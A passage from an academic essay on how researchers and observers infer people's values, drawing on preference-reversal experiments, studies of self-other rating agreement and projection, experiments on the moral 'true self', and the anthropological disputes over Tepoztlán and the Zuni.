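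Other order effects involve no obvious principle. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 per cent of Americans called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when the pollsters asked about him first, and 57 per cent did when they had just been asked about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second. Gore therefore led by 18 points when people judged each man alone, and by 3 when they judged each with the other in mind. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers similarly said that a bet's worth to him had changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything.

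### Preferences made on the spot

Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated different views of preferences with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says that they are nothing until he calls them. In their casino report, Slovic and Lichtenstein had written that a gambler's crude strategies may "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which assumes that he has such a system. By the 1990s Slovic held the last umpire's view of many preferences. He argued that people often have no preference ready when a researcher asks for one, and construct it from whatever the question brings to their attention.

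The student with two bets gave careful answers in both tasks, stood by them for half an hour, and could not say which was the mistake. If he had one true ranking of the bets and the pricing task distorted it, we might expect him to disown the price once he saw the conflict, as some people did. Of the eleven people Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one after going through the trades, and two refused to change anything.

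Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, propose a more radical theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. In their account, people act by completing patterns they have learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text. A person facing a decision in effect asks what someone like her does in a situation like this. The theory does not start from a utility function, or even from a ranking of options. People develop tastes through experience and social life, and they also learn to regard calculating the best option as appropriate on some occasions.

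In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. We could extend this account to the two bets. Playing it safe and driving a good bargain are both familiar patterns, and a request for a price suggests the second. The account would also explain the student's remark about looking rational, because he recognised a standard he was expected to meet but did not feel that it told him what the bet was worth.

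Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but claim that their theory can explain everything that theories of reward and utility explain, and more simply. The claim of simplicity is doubtful, because the theory puts a whole culture's learned patterns into each person's head. The theory's breadth is also a problem, because if a learned pattern can account for both a reversal and its absence, we need to know in advance which pattern a situation will call up. Even on this theory, there is something for an observer to find before she asks her question. Alice already had the memory that she likes apples, though she recalled it only when she saw one on the table.

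### Preferences uncovered by practice

In 1996 Plott, who had failed to remove the reversals, argued instead that people do have consistent preferences but must discover them. On his account, people answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar, but with practice, incentives and feedback their choices come to reflect what they want. Most people have never had to name a selling price for a gamble, so their early prices would be weak evidence of their preferences.

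Markets give people practice. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both inside and outside markets. Collins and James credit the study with making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as we would expect from random slips.

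But people in a market also see what others pay. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden pointed out in 2003 that this could shape preferences instead of uncovering them, and found that bids in repeated auctions tended to move towards the price in the previous round. A trader who prices the long shot at 550 and then sees it sell for 390 may realise that he values it less than he thought, or he may only learn the market price.

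Plott's account is also hard to extend to moral opinions. Someone who overprices a bet loses points within minutes, but nobody gets feedback like that on whether she really opposes e-mail surveillance.

### Disturbing a value and creating one

An experiment could separate the two readings by training several groups of people on the same bets in markets with different going prices. The groups should end up with similar rankings if people are discovering what they already prefer, whereas each group should become consistent around its own prices if their preferences come from the market. Showing only that people become consistent, or that they repeat their answers, would not tell us which reading is right. The student was perfectly steady under each procedure, choosing the safe bet all three times and pricing the long shot higher all three times.

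The two readings can also apply to different values, with questions disturbing some and creating others. To say that a question *disturbed* a value, we need evidence that the person already valued the thing to some degree, such as a diary, past conduct, or a drift back towards the old answer after the experiment. The films in Thurstone's studies disturbed an existing attitude, since their effect partly wore off. To say that a question *created* a value, we need to find that nothing about the person beforehand would have predicted her answer. The student in Lichtenstein's experiment probably formed his price of 550 points when she asked for it, but he probably already liked a sure thing, because he repeatedly cited that liking to explain his choice.

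Voting intentions hardly moved when Rieznik and colleagues switched online participants' answers and told them that, according to a complex algorithm, the answers placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. Five per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent in a group whose answers were not switched, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the 56 people in a face-to-face version changed sides, though an earlier Swedish experiment had shifted some voters. Supporters of the Argentine government were better than its opponents at noticing switches on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opponents were better at noticing switches about corruption. In Sweden, politically active people noticed more reversals of current issues than of general principles.

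People had argued about these matters and acted on them before anyone gave them a questionnaire. They may have noticed the switches because they cared more, or because they had stated their position so often that they remembered it.

Hall and colleagues consider using the trick as a test, so that an attitude would count as real only if the person who holds it noticed when someone reversed it. They are reluctant to adopt the test because it would imply that half of the Swedish population has no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The test also puts too much weight on one occasion. On the surface-account, a woman who values privacy is disposed to do and feel many things, and objecting when someone credits her with the opposite view is only one of them. She can miss one reversed sentence on a clipboard and still refuse to let her employer read her messages that evening.

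## Experiments on how people judge what others value

Psychologists have tested how well people judge the values of those they know, and how much the judges' own values affect their answers. For example, a woman who doesn't notice that a sentence on a clipboard has been reversed may have a sister who could tell researchers what she thinks about privacy. The sister has heard her complain about the cameras at work and seen her turn a letter face down when someone walks past.

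### Agreement between people and those who know them

Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, asked whether values are too subjective for other people to judge accurately. They compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by others who knew them well. The median correlation was 0.47 for four broad groups of values and 0.50 for six value factors specific to the culture. It was 0.51 for the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience), so people judged others' values about as well as their personalities.

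A correlation of 0.47 means that friends tend to give higher tradition ratings to people who say they value tradition more than most. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of the people in the top half by their own ratings will also be in the top half by their friends' ratings, compared with 50 per cent if the friends were guessing.

Careless or inconsistent answers lower the correlation between two ratings. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the ratings' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in a rating that isn't random error. If both reliabilities were 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.47 would become 0.67. After such a correction, Dobewall and colleagues found median correlations above 0.65 for both sets of values and for the traits. They conclude that researchers can use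 ratings by others to check self-ratings.

The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them can't show whether people in general flatter themselves. If everyone rated their own interest in power one point too low, the correlation would stay the same, because it depends only on how people compare with one another.

An error that two people share is worse, because it raises the correlation between their ratings. Suppose Marta wrongly believes that she doesn't care about status, and has often told her friend so. Both of them will rate her too low on it, and their agreement will look like accuracy.

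A simple model shows how large this effect could be. If a person's real value and random error contribute equally to each rating, the two ratings correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.71 with the real value. If the raters also share an error as large as each of the other parts, their agreement rises to 0.67, but each rating's correlation with the real value falls to 0.58. Correcting for reliability would not fix this, because the correction treats only the raters' disagreement as error.

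However, Marta's friend may rely on her words less than Marta thinks. In the six experiments in *Value Revelations*, people thought that what they said about their values revealed more about them than their listeners thought it did. This seems to be because people feel they hold their most important values with special intensity. A researcher could also reduce shared error by asking two people who know Marta from different parts of her life and have never met.

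### Seeing one's own values in other people

A friend who knows little about Marta might assume the two of them are alike. Psychologists call this tendency *assumed similarity* and measure it by the correlation between how people see themselves and how they see others, after accounting for any actual similarity. *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity* (Thielmann, Rau and Locke, 2022) reviews earlier findings that the tendency is much stronger for some personality traits than for others. The average correlation was 0.42 for honesty–humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, and 0.29 for openness to experience. For the other four traits in the same model of personality, it was between 0.01 and 0.12.

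One explanation for assumed similarity is that people use themselves as a guide when they lack information about someone. If so, assumed similarity should be strong for traits that are hard to see, but the evidence for neuroticism, one such trait, is inconsistent. It should also appear for every trait when people know nothing relevant about the person they are judging, but researchers have still found it for only some traits. Another explanation is that people want others to share their values. This fits the pattern better, because honesty–humility and openness are the two traits in the model most closely related to values.

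Thielmann and colleagues tested another explanation for why people who rate themselves as kind might also rate strangers as kind. Kind people may be more likely than others to think well of everyone, whether or not they believe strangers are like them. If so, they would also rate those strangers as punctual and clever.

In two studies, with 2,287 and 3,563 participants, people rated themselves and ten strangers each. Few people resemble all ten strangers, so real similarity is unlikely to explain a correlation between people's self-ratings and their average ratings of the strangers. Thielmann and colleagues corrected for how favourably each person rated others in general, which weakened assumed similarity considerably but did not remove it. In one study it remained only for honesty–humility and openness, and was of meaningful size on only one of the two self-report measures. In the other,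 it was stronger for traits more closely related to values, even after the researchers allowed for how desirable each trait is. People therefore seem to project some of what they value onto strangers, though less than the earlier correlations suggested. This evidence about values is indirect because participants rated traits rather than values.

*Wishful Perceiving* (Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies of how people's values affect the way they see those close to them. The studies had 2,225 participants, from Israel, Italy, Poland and Finland according to Hebrew University's *Do We Really Know Our Loved Ones?* In each study, people reported their own values and described the values, behaviour or traits of someone close to them, who answered the same questions about themselves. People tended to see their own values in the other person's values and behaviour, even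 after the researchers controlled for that person's own answers. This was true of spouses, romantic partners, parents, children and friends, and there was some evidence that the tendency was stronger in better relationships.

### Separating accuracy from projection

When two people are alike, accuracy and projection produce the same ratings. Suppose Nora rates herself 5 on tradition, her brother Per rates himself 5, and Nora rates him 5. She may know him well, or she may have assumed he is like her. If self-ratings across many pairs correlated at 0.3, people who copied their own answers would show self–other agreement of 0.3 without knowing anything about the other person. For copying alone to produce the agreement of 0.47 that Dobewall and colleagues found, the pairs' self-ratings would have to correlate at 0.47 or higher.

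Pairs who differ are more informative. If Per rated himself 2 and Nora rated him 3, her rating would be a third of the way from his answer to her own. Researchers can combine many such pairs by fitting an equation:

rating of the other person = *a* × that person's own answer + *b* × the rater's own answer + a constant

The weight *a* measures accuracy and the weight *b* measures projection. If *a* is two thirds, *b* is one third and the constant is zero, the equation gives 3 when Per's answer is 2 and gives 5 when Per's answer is 5, so it fits both cases. A person can therefore be fairly accurate and still project.

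Thielmann and colleagues point out that this method depends on the accuracy of the other person's self-report. Suppose Per is as traditional as Nora, and she knows it and rates him 5, but he hurries through the form and gives himself a 4. The analysis will count some of her accurate knowledge as projection. Since relatives and friends often resemble each other, errors like this could make Ginosar Yaari and colleagues' estimates of projection too high. Goodwill could have a similar effect because, as *Motivational Interdependence in Couple Relationships* notes, people tend to see their partners too positively. The studies of strangers largely avoid both problems and still found projection, though it was weaker, so the effect in close relationships is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

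People don't project their values onto everyone. *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey in which 210 German students rated how important ten values were to themselves, to their family and to their country. The students' own ratings correlated with those for their family at between 0.43 and 0.70, depending on the value, but hardly at all with those for their country (−0.11 to 0.17). On a six-point scale, they rated the importance of power at 2.94 for themselves, 2.93 for their family and 4.94 for their country. The students could really be similar to their families, whose members were not surveyed. The country ratings suggest that people's views of what their compatriots value depend little on their own values. Hanel and colleagues suggest that these views come partly from meeting strangers in places such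 as shops and business settings, which bring out an interest in power and success.

### Two men torn between belief and impulse

Nora can at least compare her guess with what Per says about himself. In *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing* (2009), Knobe and Roedder studied a harder case, in which a man's beliefs conflict with his impulses. Newman and colleagues reprint two of their stories, which are mirror images of each other.

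In one story, Jim lives among people who believe in racial equality, and he agrees with them. But he sometimes feels drawn towards racial discrimination and acts on the feeling, and he wishes he could stop. In the other, Jim lives among racists and shares their beliefs. But he sometimes feels drawn towards treating people equally and acts on the feeling, and he wishes he could stop. The second Jim is loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in a runaway slave but can't bring himself to do it.

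If valuing something means wanting to want it, or believing it valuable, then neither version of Jim values what his impulses draw him towards. Readers agreed that the Jim with racist impulses did not value what they drew him towards, but they tended to say that the Jim with egalitarian impulses did value racial equality.

Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 54 students. Each student read one story and rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

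| Statement | Impulse towards equality | Impulse towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him towards it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him towards it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him towards it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The difference in the first row is large, at slightly more than one standard deviation, though on average readers agreed only mildly that the egalitarian Jim values equality. Readers gave similar ratings for his feelings and beliefs in both stories, so they had not misread one of them. Their ratings differed for his "true self", which the questionnaire explained as the person he really is deep down. Newman and colleagues suggest that people assume everyone has a true self that is morally good, and count an impulse as valuing to the extent that it comes from that self. A statistical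 analysis supported this by showing that the true-self ratings accounted for much of the difference in the valuing ratings.

That analysis is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the students answered the question about the true self just after the one about valuing and may have taken the two to mean much the same thing. In a later experiment, Newman and colleagues therefore directly changed what readers believed about the true self, and conclude that this belief causes the difference.

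A morally neutral story could show what part Jim's own approval plays in readers' judgments. The Experimental Philosophy Blog proposes one about Sandra, a student who is strongly drawn to one subject but thinks, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. She stays up at night reading about the first subject, though she wishes she weren't drawn to it. If readers say she values the second subject, then a person's own approval affects their judgments when they have no moral view of the options.

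### Different readers of the same story

The two stories about Jim differ in what he is drawn to. Another of Knobe and Roedder's experiments, which Kauppinen describes, gave the same story to two kinds of reader, so it shows more directly whether the answer depends on who is reading. In the story, Susan grew up religious but became an atheist at college. She now believes that sex before marriage is acceptable and wants to sleep with her fiancé, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't feel guilty. Members of a Mormon Bible study group thought that refraining from sex before marriage was good and said that Susan valued it. People in a Manhattan park thought it was neither good nor bad, and did not say that she valued it.

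This is the most direct evidence that an observer's morals affect what she thinks someone else values. But the groups also differed in experience. The Mormons probably knew more people with a strict upbringing, so they may have had better grounds for thinking that guilt like Susan's is deep-seated.

In a 2014 study, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe compared liberal and conservative Americans. Some participants read about a man who feels a strong distaste for homosexuality but concludes on reflection that it is acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desires other men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to the man's true self and the condemning belief did not, while conservatives tended to say the opposite. So neither group consistently identified the true self with a man's considered beliefs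 or with his feelings.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two other experiments from the same paper with 803 Americans. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Participants judged whether changes in a person's behaviour reflected that person's true self. As in the original, they said this more often about changes for the better than about changes for the worse.

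In the other experiment, participants saw more of the true self in changes that fitted their own political and moral views. The effect was much larger in the replication than in the original. Researchers measured it with *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation that goes with one factor after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. It was 0.04 in the original (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.11) and 0.35 in the replication (0.29 to 0.41).

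The intervals don't overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Politics may have come to matter more to how Americans see each other, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. Sergio Barbosa raised another possibility in his review, which appears with Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*. Participants had stated their politics before the main task, which might have encouraged them to answer consistently with those statements. But he thought the effects were too solid for this to change them significantly.

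The replication strengthens the evidence that people see their own morals in others' true selves. It is weaker evidence about valuing, because Lee and Feldman did not ask what anyone valued. Applying their results to valuing requires assuming that judgements about someone's true self go together with judgements about what that person values, as they did in the small study of Jim.

### Whether the observers are mistaken

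Knobe and Roedder take the results at face value. They hold that the goodness of a thing affects whether someone counts as valuing it, though perhaps only enough to decide close cases, such as that of a man as divided as Jim.

If they are right, the readers are using the word "values" correctly. The Mormons and the people in the park could agree about everything in Susan's mind and still disagree about whether she values abstinence, because they disagree about whether abstinence is good. Whoever is wrong about abstinence would be wrong about Susan's values too. A psychologist would then have to settle moral questions to report what people value in the everyday sense. She could avoid this by defining "valuing" in purely psychological terms, as researchers usually do, but the friends who fill in her forms may still be using the word in its everyday sense.

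Kauppinen, who also thinks that the everyday word is purely psychological, argues that readers fill in the two mirror-image stories differently. A divided man is puzzling, so people interpret him charitably to make sense of him. Readers can easily imagine experiences that have made the Jim who lives among racists doubt what he was taught, so his egalitarian impulse looks like the beginning of a change of mind. They find it much harder to imagine the other Jim gradually discovering that equality is wrong, so his racist impulse looks like a glitch.

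On this account the readers are making a reasonable guess. Kauppinen argues that a random person is more likely than not to know that it is wrong to kick a man on the ground, so we do better to start by assuming that people value what is good. But two groups can both be charitable in this way and still disagree about Susan, in which case at most one of them is right. The Mormons imagine that her guilt has deep roots, while the people in the park imagine that it is left over from childhood.

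Kauppinen also proposed testing his account by asking readers about things the story leaves out. One question would be whether Jim feels bad when he sees someone in serious pain, whatever that person's race. Readers who say yes should be more likely to say that he values equality. The similar ratings for feelings and beliefs in the study by Newman and colleagues don't count against his account, because the stories had already told readers what Jim felt and believed. The difference over the true self is closer to what Kauppinen would expect, since he suggested in 2006 that we credit a divided person with the attitudes we think are more deeply anchored in their true self.

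Gonnerman suggests instead that the mechanisms people use to read others' minds are biased. If so, people who read about Jim are making a mistake by their own standards, because they mean to report what is in his mind but let their approval affect the report. Such a bias might also explain why similar differences appear when people judge things other than valuing. In another experiment by Newman and colleagues, 161 people read about someone who feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with life. They rated this person's happiness at 6.25 out of 7 when the person's life was morally good, and at 5.21 when it was morally bad.

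These results make it less likely that the effect is specific to the concept of valuing, but they don't settle whether it is an error. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe argues that moral considerations are part of people's basic ability to understand one another, and do not merely interfere with it. In *When do circumstances excuse?*, Cullen found that people's moral attitudes often predicted which explanation of an action they preferred far better than their beliefs about what the action depended on. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that people are reasoning carefully about causes. For example, highly prejudiced participants were much more likely to explain a sexual encounter between two men by something like stress.

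A reader can reach the same answer through charity or bias, so we need evidence about the person she is judging to tell whether her assumption is a good one. Researchers could follow real people who are torn as Jim is and see which side shows in their later choices, feelings and friendships. The lean towards the good side is a sensible assumption if readers who have it predict these outcomes better than readers who weigh both sides equally, and a bias if they predict them worse.

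Until someone does this, a researcher who asks others to judge a divided person's values can at least choose judges with different moral views. Mormons and people in a Manhattan park gave different answers about Susan, which showed Knobe and Roedder that the answer depended on whom they asked. This is harder in Jim's case, because nearly everyone a researcher could recruit would condemn racial discrimination. If these judges all lean the same way, their ratings could agree closely and still be wrong.

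## Anthropologists who saw different values in the same community

In two well-known cases, anthropologists gave very different accounts of the same people. Anthropologists may live in a community for months, eat with its families and hear their quarrels, so we might expect them to agree much more closely than the readers who disagreed about Susan, who had only a short story to go on.

### Two accounts of Tepoztlán

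The American anthropologist Robert Redfield studied Tepoztlán, a village in the mountains south of Mexico City, from late 1926 to the middle of 1927, mostly by watching daily life and talking to informants. His book *Tepoztlan: A Mexican Village* (1930) describes a largely harmonious community with a shared tradition and a year organized around religious festivals.

Oscar Lewis began a new study of the village in 1943 and returned several times in the 1940s. He had more help than Redfield. His team surveyed households, searched local records and gave psychological tests, and some assistants lived with families. In *Life in a Mexican Village: Tepoztlán Restudied* (1951), he described individualism, political feuds, poverty, and widespread envy and distrust. McGoodwin (1978), in *No Matter How We Asked Them, They Convinced Us That They Suffer*, calls the two accounts "practically opposite".

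*Oscar Lewis y su aporte al enfoque de las historias de vida* (Aceves Lozano, 1994) describes Lewis as eager for controversy when he arrived in Mexico at 29. But in a letter to Redfield in May 1948, Lewis said that he had planned his study as a supplement to Redfield's earlier one and had not foreseen that they would disagree. The letter is weak evidence of his motives, since he had good reason to be tactful with the man he was about to contradict.

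### Redfield's replies

*Ideal Types and Aging Glands* (Stocking and Redfield, 1989) prints Redfield's side of his correspondence with Lewis. Lewis had sent him an account of one family, and Redfield's wife Margaret, who had been with him in Tepoztlán, wrote a critique of it. She wrote that if culture is what gives life order and significance, the account had "very little of culture in it". Lewis replied that it was "sheer Rousseauian romanticism" to think that people in such villages are less frustrated or treat each other better.

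Redfield agreed that their relationships were not necessarily better, and said researchers should investigate whether they were less frustrated. But he had not found the villagers hostile. They had opened their doors to him and wanted to talk. He wondered whether this was just his experience or whether the mood of the village had changed in 22 years. He also suspected that the woman Lewis had sent to live with the family knew only the culture of her own town or city, and so had missed things that a trained anthropologist would have noticed.

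Lewis also objected to Redfield's general theory, which contrasts city life with a "folk society" that is isolated, homogeneous and traditional. He thought it rested on the old idea of the noble savage. In an unpublished reply, Redfield called this exaggerated, but admitted that he admired how the village's culture gave people a sense of what life is about. He added that there was much in Tepoztlán he did not like, and that Lewis had values too, since Lewis wanted the villagers to grow more food and replace magic with science. Redfield compared Lewis's criticisms to "blaming the parlor lamp for not cooking the soup", because the folk society was only an imagined extreme that helped researchers think of questions.

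This defence is only partly convincing. Redfield said that his experience of Tepoztlán had led him to develop the idea of a folk society. An idea that draws attention to what villagers share can lead a researcher to overlook their feuds, even if the idea is not itself a claim.

In *The Little Community* (1955), Redfield attributed the disagreement to a hidden question behind each book. His was "What do these people enjoy?" and Lewis's was "What do these people suffer from?" Lewis, who had read the manuscript, agreed that he had asked what made the villagers unhappy. He had done so because he thought Redfield had already investigated what made them happy. His question therefore doesn't necessarily show that he was gloomier than Redfield, since a second researcher often studies what the first did not. In *The Children of Sanchez* (Lewis 1967), he complained that researchers knew little about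 what poor people in less developed countries enjoy, worry about and argue about.

Neither question is quite the same as asking what people value. A villager may enjoy gossip without valuing it, and may suffer from her neighbours' distrust because she values trust. The people of Tepoztlán could have been as envious and quarrelsome as Lewis reported and still have valued cooperation. His findings would be evidence against that only if the villagers were content to live that way, or felt no guilt or regret about their quarrels. The two books therefore differ more clearly on how the villagers treated each other than on what they valued.

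### Restraint among the Zuni

Anthropologists had a similar dispute about the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, especially the Zuni and the Hopi. In *Patterns of Culture*, Benedict (1934) wrote that the Zuni value "sobriety and inoffensiveness above all other virtues". She called their culture *Apollonian*, meaning that it favours moderation, and contrasted it with the *Dionysian* cultures of the Great Plains, where people prized visions, daring and open grief.

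Benedict supported this with scenes from her stay in Zuni. In one, a family had lent her a house that another family also claimed. One morning, a man from the rival side began cutting the weeds in the yard, a job that is the owner's privilege. The owner's husband was serving as a priest that year and was not allowed to be angry, so he sat against the wall and chewed a leaf. His wife told Benedict that the weeding was an insult. The man finished the yard and went home without anyone saying a word to him.

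Benedict also reported that the ideal Zuni man never tries to lead. When a ceremonial group needs officers, the men are shut in their chamber until one of them runs out of excuses. In the folk tales she mentions, good men are always unwilling to take office, but they always accept it in the end. So we can't tell from a man's excuses how much he wants the office, just as we couldn't tell from the polite guest's behaviour whether she wanted the last apple.

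Li An-che, a Chinese anthropologist who had lived with a Zuni family, made this kind of objection in 1937. He thought that the Zuni did compete for position, and that a modest manner was compatible with ambition. Ruth Bunzel, who also studied the Zuni, had remarked that their prayer repeats a fixed formula and is not a spontaneous outpouring of the heart. Li asked why repetition should exclude feeling. Bennett (1946), in *The Interpretation of Pueblo Culture*, thinks that Bunzel had unconsciously applied an American standard that sincere feeling must be spontaneous.

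### Bennett's diagnosis

Bennett argued that anthropologists had developed two readings of Pueblo life from largely the same facts. In the "organic" reading, which he found in Benedict and Laura Thompson, a harmonious view of the universe unites religion, art and work, and people cooperate willingly. In the "repression" reading, which he found in Esther Goldfrank and Dorothy Eggan, the harmony hides anxiety and hostility, and adults force children to conform. Thompson thought the Hopi worked together spontaneously, while Goldfrank thought that irrigation farming required cooperation and that the Pueblos achieved it through years of often harsh conditioning.

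Bennett traced the readings to the anthropologists' own preferences. Thompson's vocabulary, which includes "harmonious", "notable achievement" and "consummate skill", suggested to him that she approved of close-knit communities. Goldfrank called the emotional restraint a Pueblo man needs "the price he pays", which suggested that she preferred individual freedom. Thompson cared most about the result, and Goldfrank about the means of getting it. Bennett concluded that further visits to the Pueblos could not settle which deserved more emphasis.

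Bennett acknowledged that he had seen only three Pueblo dances and spent two hours in Zuni. He also grouped the Zuni and the Hopi together, which may have made some disagreements look larger than they were. For example, Benedict described the whipping of Zuni boys at their initiation as mild and protective, while Bennett cites accounts of terrifying ceremonies among the Hopi, so the two descriptions could both be accurate.

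The evidence from vocabulary is also weak. Thompson may have emphasised harmony because she liked it, or come to like the Hopi because she found them harmonious. Bennett acknowledged that someone would have to interview the anthropologists to learn why they held their values. He had better evidence when he compared what they left out. He cited a review in which Mischa Titiev complained that Thompson barely mentioned the 1906 split of the Hopi village of Oraibi. An account of a society's cohesion should cover such a split, whatever its author thinks of close-knit communities.

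Benedict did, however, include some evidence against her own view. She reported that if a man had an air of authority, the Zuni might accuse him of witchcraft and hang him by the thumbs until he confessed. Goldfrank could have used the same fact as evidence of repression. Both readings imply that the Zuni expect restraint from one another, but they differ on whether a quiet man values restraint or mainly fears his neighbours.

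More fieldwork could help answer that question, though it can't settle which facts matter most. A researcher could find out whether people stay restrained when nobody could accuse them, whether they feel ashamed of an outburst no one saw, and whether those who move away raise their children the same way. The answers might differ from person to person. They would not settle whether the villagers sacrifice too much for peace, because that is a value judgement.

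### The same questions for five communities

A group of Harvard researchers tried to make the results depend less on who was observing. From 1949 they studied five communities in western New Mexico: Zuni, Navajo, Mormon, Spanish-American, and homesteaders from Texas. Vogt (1956) explained in *A Study of Values* that all five lived in the same semi-arid region, and that the researchers wanted to know how their values were connected with their different ways of life.

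Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck published the main comparison in *Variations in Value Orientations* (1961). They assumed that every society has to answer a few basic questions, that each question has a limited number of possible answers, and that every society contains people who favour each answer. Societies would differ in how they rank the answers. Their interviews covered four of these basic questions.

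| Question | Answers to rank |
|---|---|
| Whose wishes should guide a group? | Those of its elders or leaders, those of the group as a whole, or those of each individual |
| Which time matters most? | Past, present or future |
| How do people stand to nature? | Subject to it, in harmony with it, or in control of it |
| What kind of activity is best? | Being or doing |

The schedule had just over twenty items, most of them short stories about situations that country people would recognise. In one, a man has lost most of his livestock. Respondents chose between saying that nobody can prevent such losses, that he should have taken better precautions, and that he had failed to live in the right way and keep things in harmony. The researchers interviewed about a hundred people, roughly twenty from each community.

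People within a community tended to rank the answers alike, though no community was unanimous. The rankings differed between communities. The Spanish-Americans, for example, leaned towards the present and towards being, while the Texans gave more weight to doing and to controlling nature.

The samples were too small for precise comparisons. If 14 out of 20 randomly chosen people put the same answer first, the true share in their community could easily be anywhere from 50 to 85 per cent. But another researcher can check the result by putting the same story to other people, which is an advantage over the books about Tepoztlán.

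As with Schwartz's questionnaires, though, people could respond only to the questions the researchers had included. The Zuni were one of the five communities, but the schedule could not settle the dispute about them because the researchers did not ask whether a man who hides his anger thinks this is right or fears an accusation. The researchers also depended on earlier fieldwork, since the story about losing livestock could serve as a test only if they knew that this was a familiar misfortune in all five places.

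### Explaining the disagreement about Tepoztlán

In 1954 Redfield wrote to Lewis that many things probably explained the differences between their accounts. He listed the questions they had asked, changes in the village, advances in methods of study, and personal differences between the two men.

Changes in the village, such as the new road that connected it with the city of Cuernavaca in the 1930s, can't be the whole explanation. Fighting reached Tepoztlán during Redfield's stay in early 1927, and he moved his family to Mexico City, so the village was not peaceful even then. The Pueblo dispute also shows that anthropologists can disagree in this way when working from much the same material.

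The two men may also have relied on different people. Tepoztlán had 3,836 inhabitants in 1921, according to the University of Idaho's *Tepoztlan*, and nobody can get to know that many people well in a few months. Someone who attends festivals sees neighbours at their most cooperative, while an assistant who lives with a family hears what they say about the neighbours afterwards. Lewis changed both the informants and the methods, so we can't separate their effects.

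The observers' own values probably affected what they reported, as Redfield half admitted. Lewis cared about poverty and illness and wrote a great deal about them. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because he also had a practical reason to choose those subjects, since Redfield had already written about the festivals. Any such influence differs from the projection that psychologists have found in the laboratory, where people assume that others share their values, because Lewis did not think that the villagers shared his enthusiasm for science.

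Redfield doubted that anyone could ever fully compare his materials with Lewis's. To test whether such disagreements come from the researchers' outlooks or their questions, two researchers with different outlooks would have to work in a village at the same time, and exchange families and questions halfway through. If their reports changed with the questions, the questions would explain much of the disagreement, but if each kept finding the same things, we would have better reason to attribute it to the researchers' outlooks.

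### What an observer learns by living there

Fieldworkers can discover what an act means to the people involved, whereas someone designing a test usually has to assume it. Benedict gives the example of the Hopi snake dance, in which men dance with rattlesnakes. By her account, the dancers know that the snakes' poison sacs have been emptied, so they are performing a solemn ceremony, not seeking danger. A spectator who didn't know this might conclude that the Hopi value daring.

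Anthropologists can also notice values that no questionnaire designer thought to include. When a Zuni husband's affair became common gossip, a white trader urged the man's wife to make a show of authority. She told the anthropologist that she had simply stopped washing his clothes. "Then he knew that I knew that everybody knew," she said, and he gave up the other woman. A questionnaire item about this would be hard to write without already knowing what unwashed clothes meant in that house. Someone who had lived there could write one and then ask other Zuni wives whether they would have done the same.

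## Whether detecting a value requires understanding it

The anthropologist in Zuni could hardly have worked out what the wife meant by a pile of dirty clothes, so the wife had to tell her. Philosophers disagree about how much an observer must understand before she can tell what other people value, and about whether she must share their values.

Imagine an anthropologist called Clara who moves to a village where people admire chastity, which she considers a relic. Someone might claim that she can't detect this value unless she meets one of these conditions, each more demanding than the one before:

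- She has the concept of chastity, so she can tell a chaste person from a shy one.
- She can see the appeal of chastity, meaning what the villagers admire in it and why someone might.
- She shares the value, and so thinks well of chastity herself.

### Davidson's interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argues that we can't find out what anyone wants without relying on our own values. He makes the case in two essays from the 1980s, "Expressing Evaluations" and "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values", collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He imagines an interpreter who doesn't know a word of a speaker's language and is trying to learn what the speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes and wants.

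An interpreter can't work out separately what a speaker believes, wants and means. Suppose he looks out of the window, utters a sentence and picks up an umbrella. If he wants to stay dry, he probably believes it is raining, and the sentence may mean that it is. If he wants shade, he probably believes the sun is out, and the sentence may mean that instead. She also can't start by looking for words like "good", because people can express approval in almost any words. We praise a Camembert by calling it ripe, and one car enthusiast can praise a car to another by mentioning its gear ratios.

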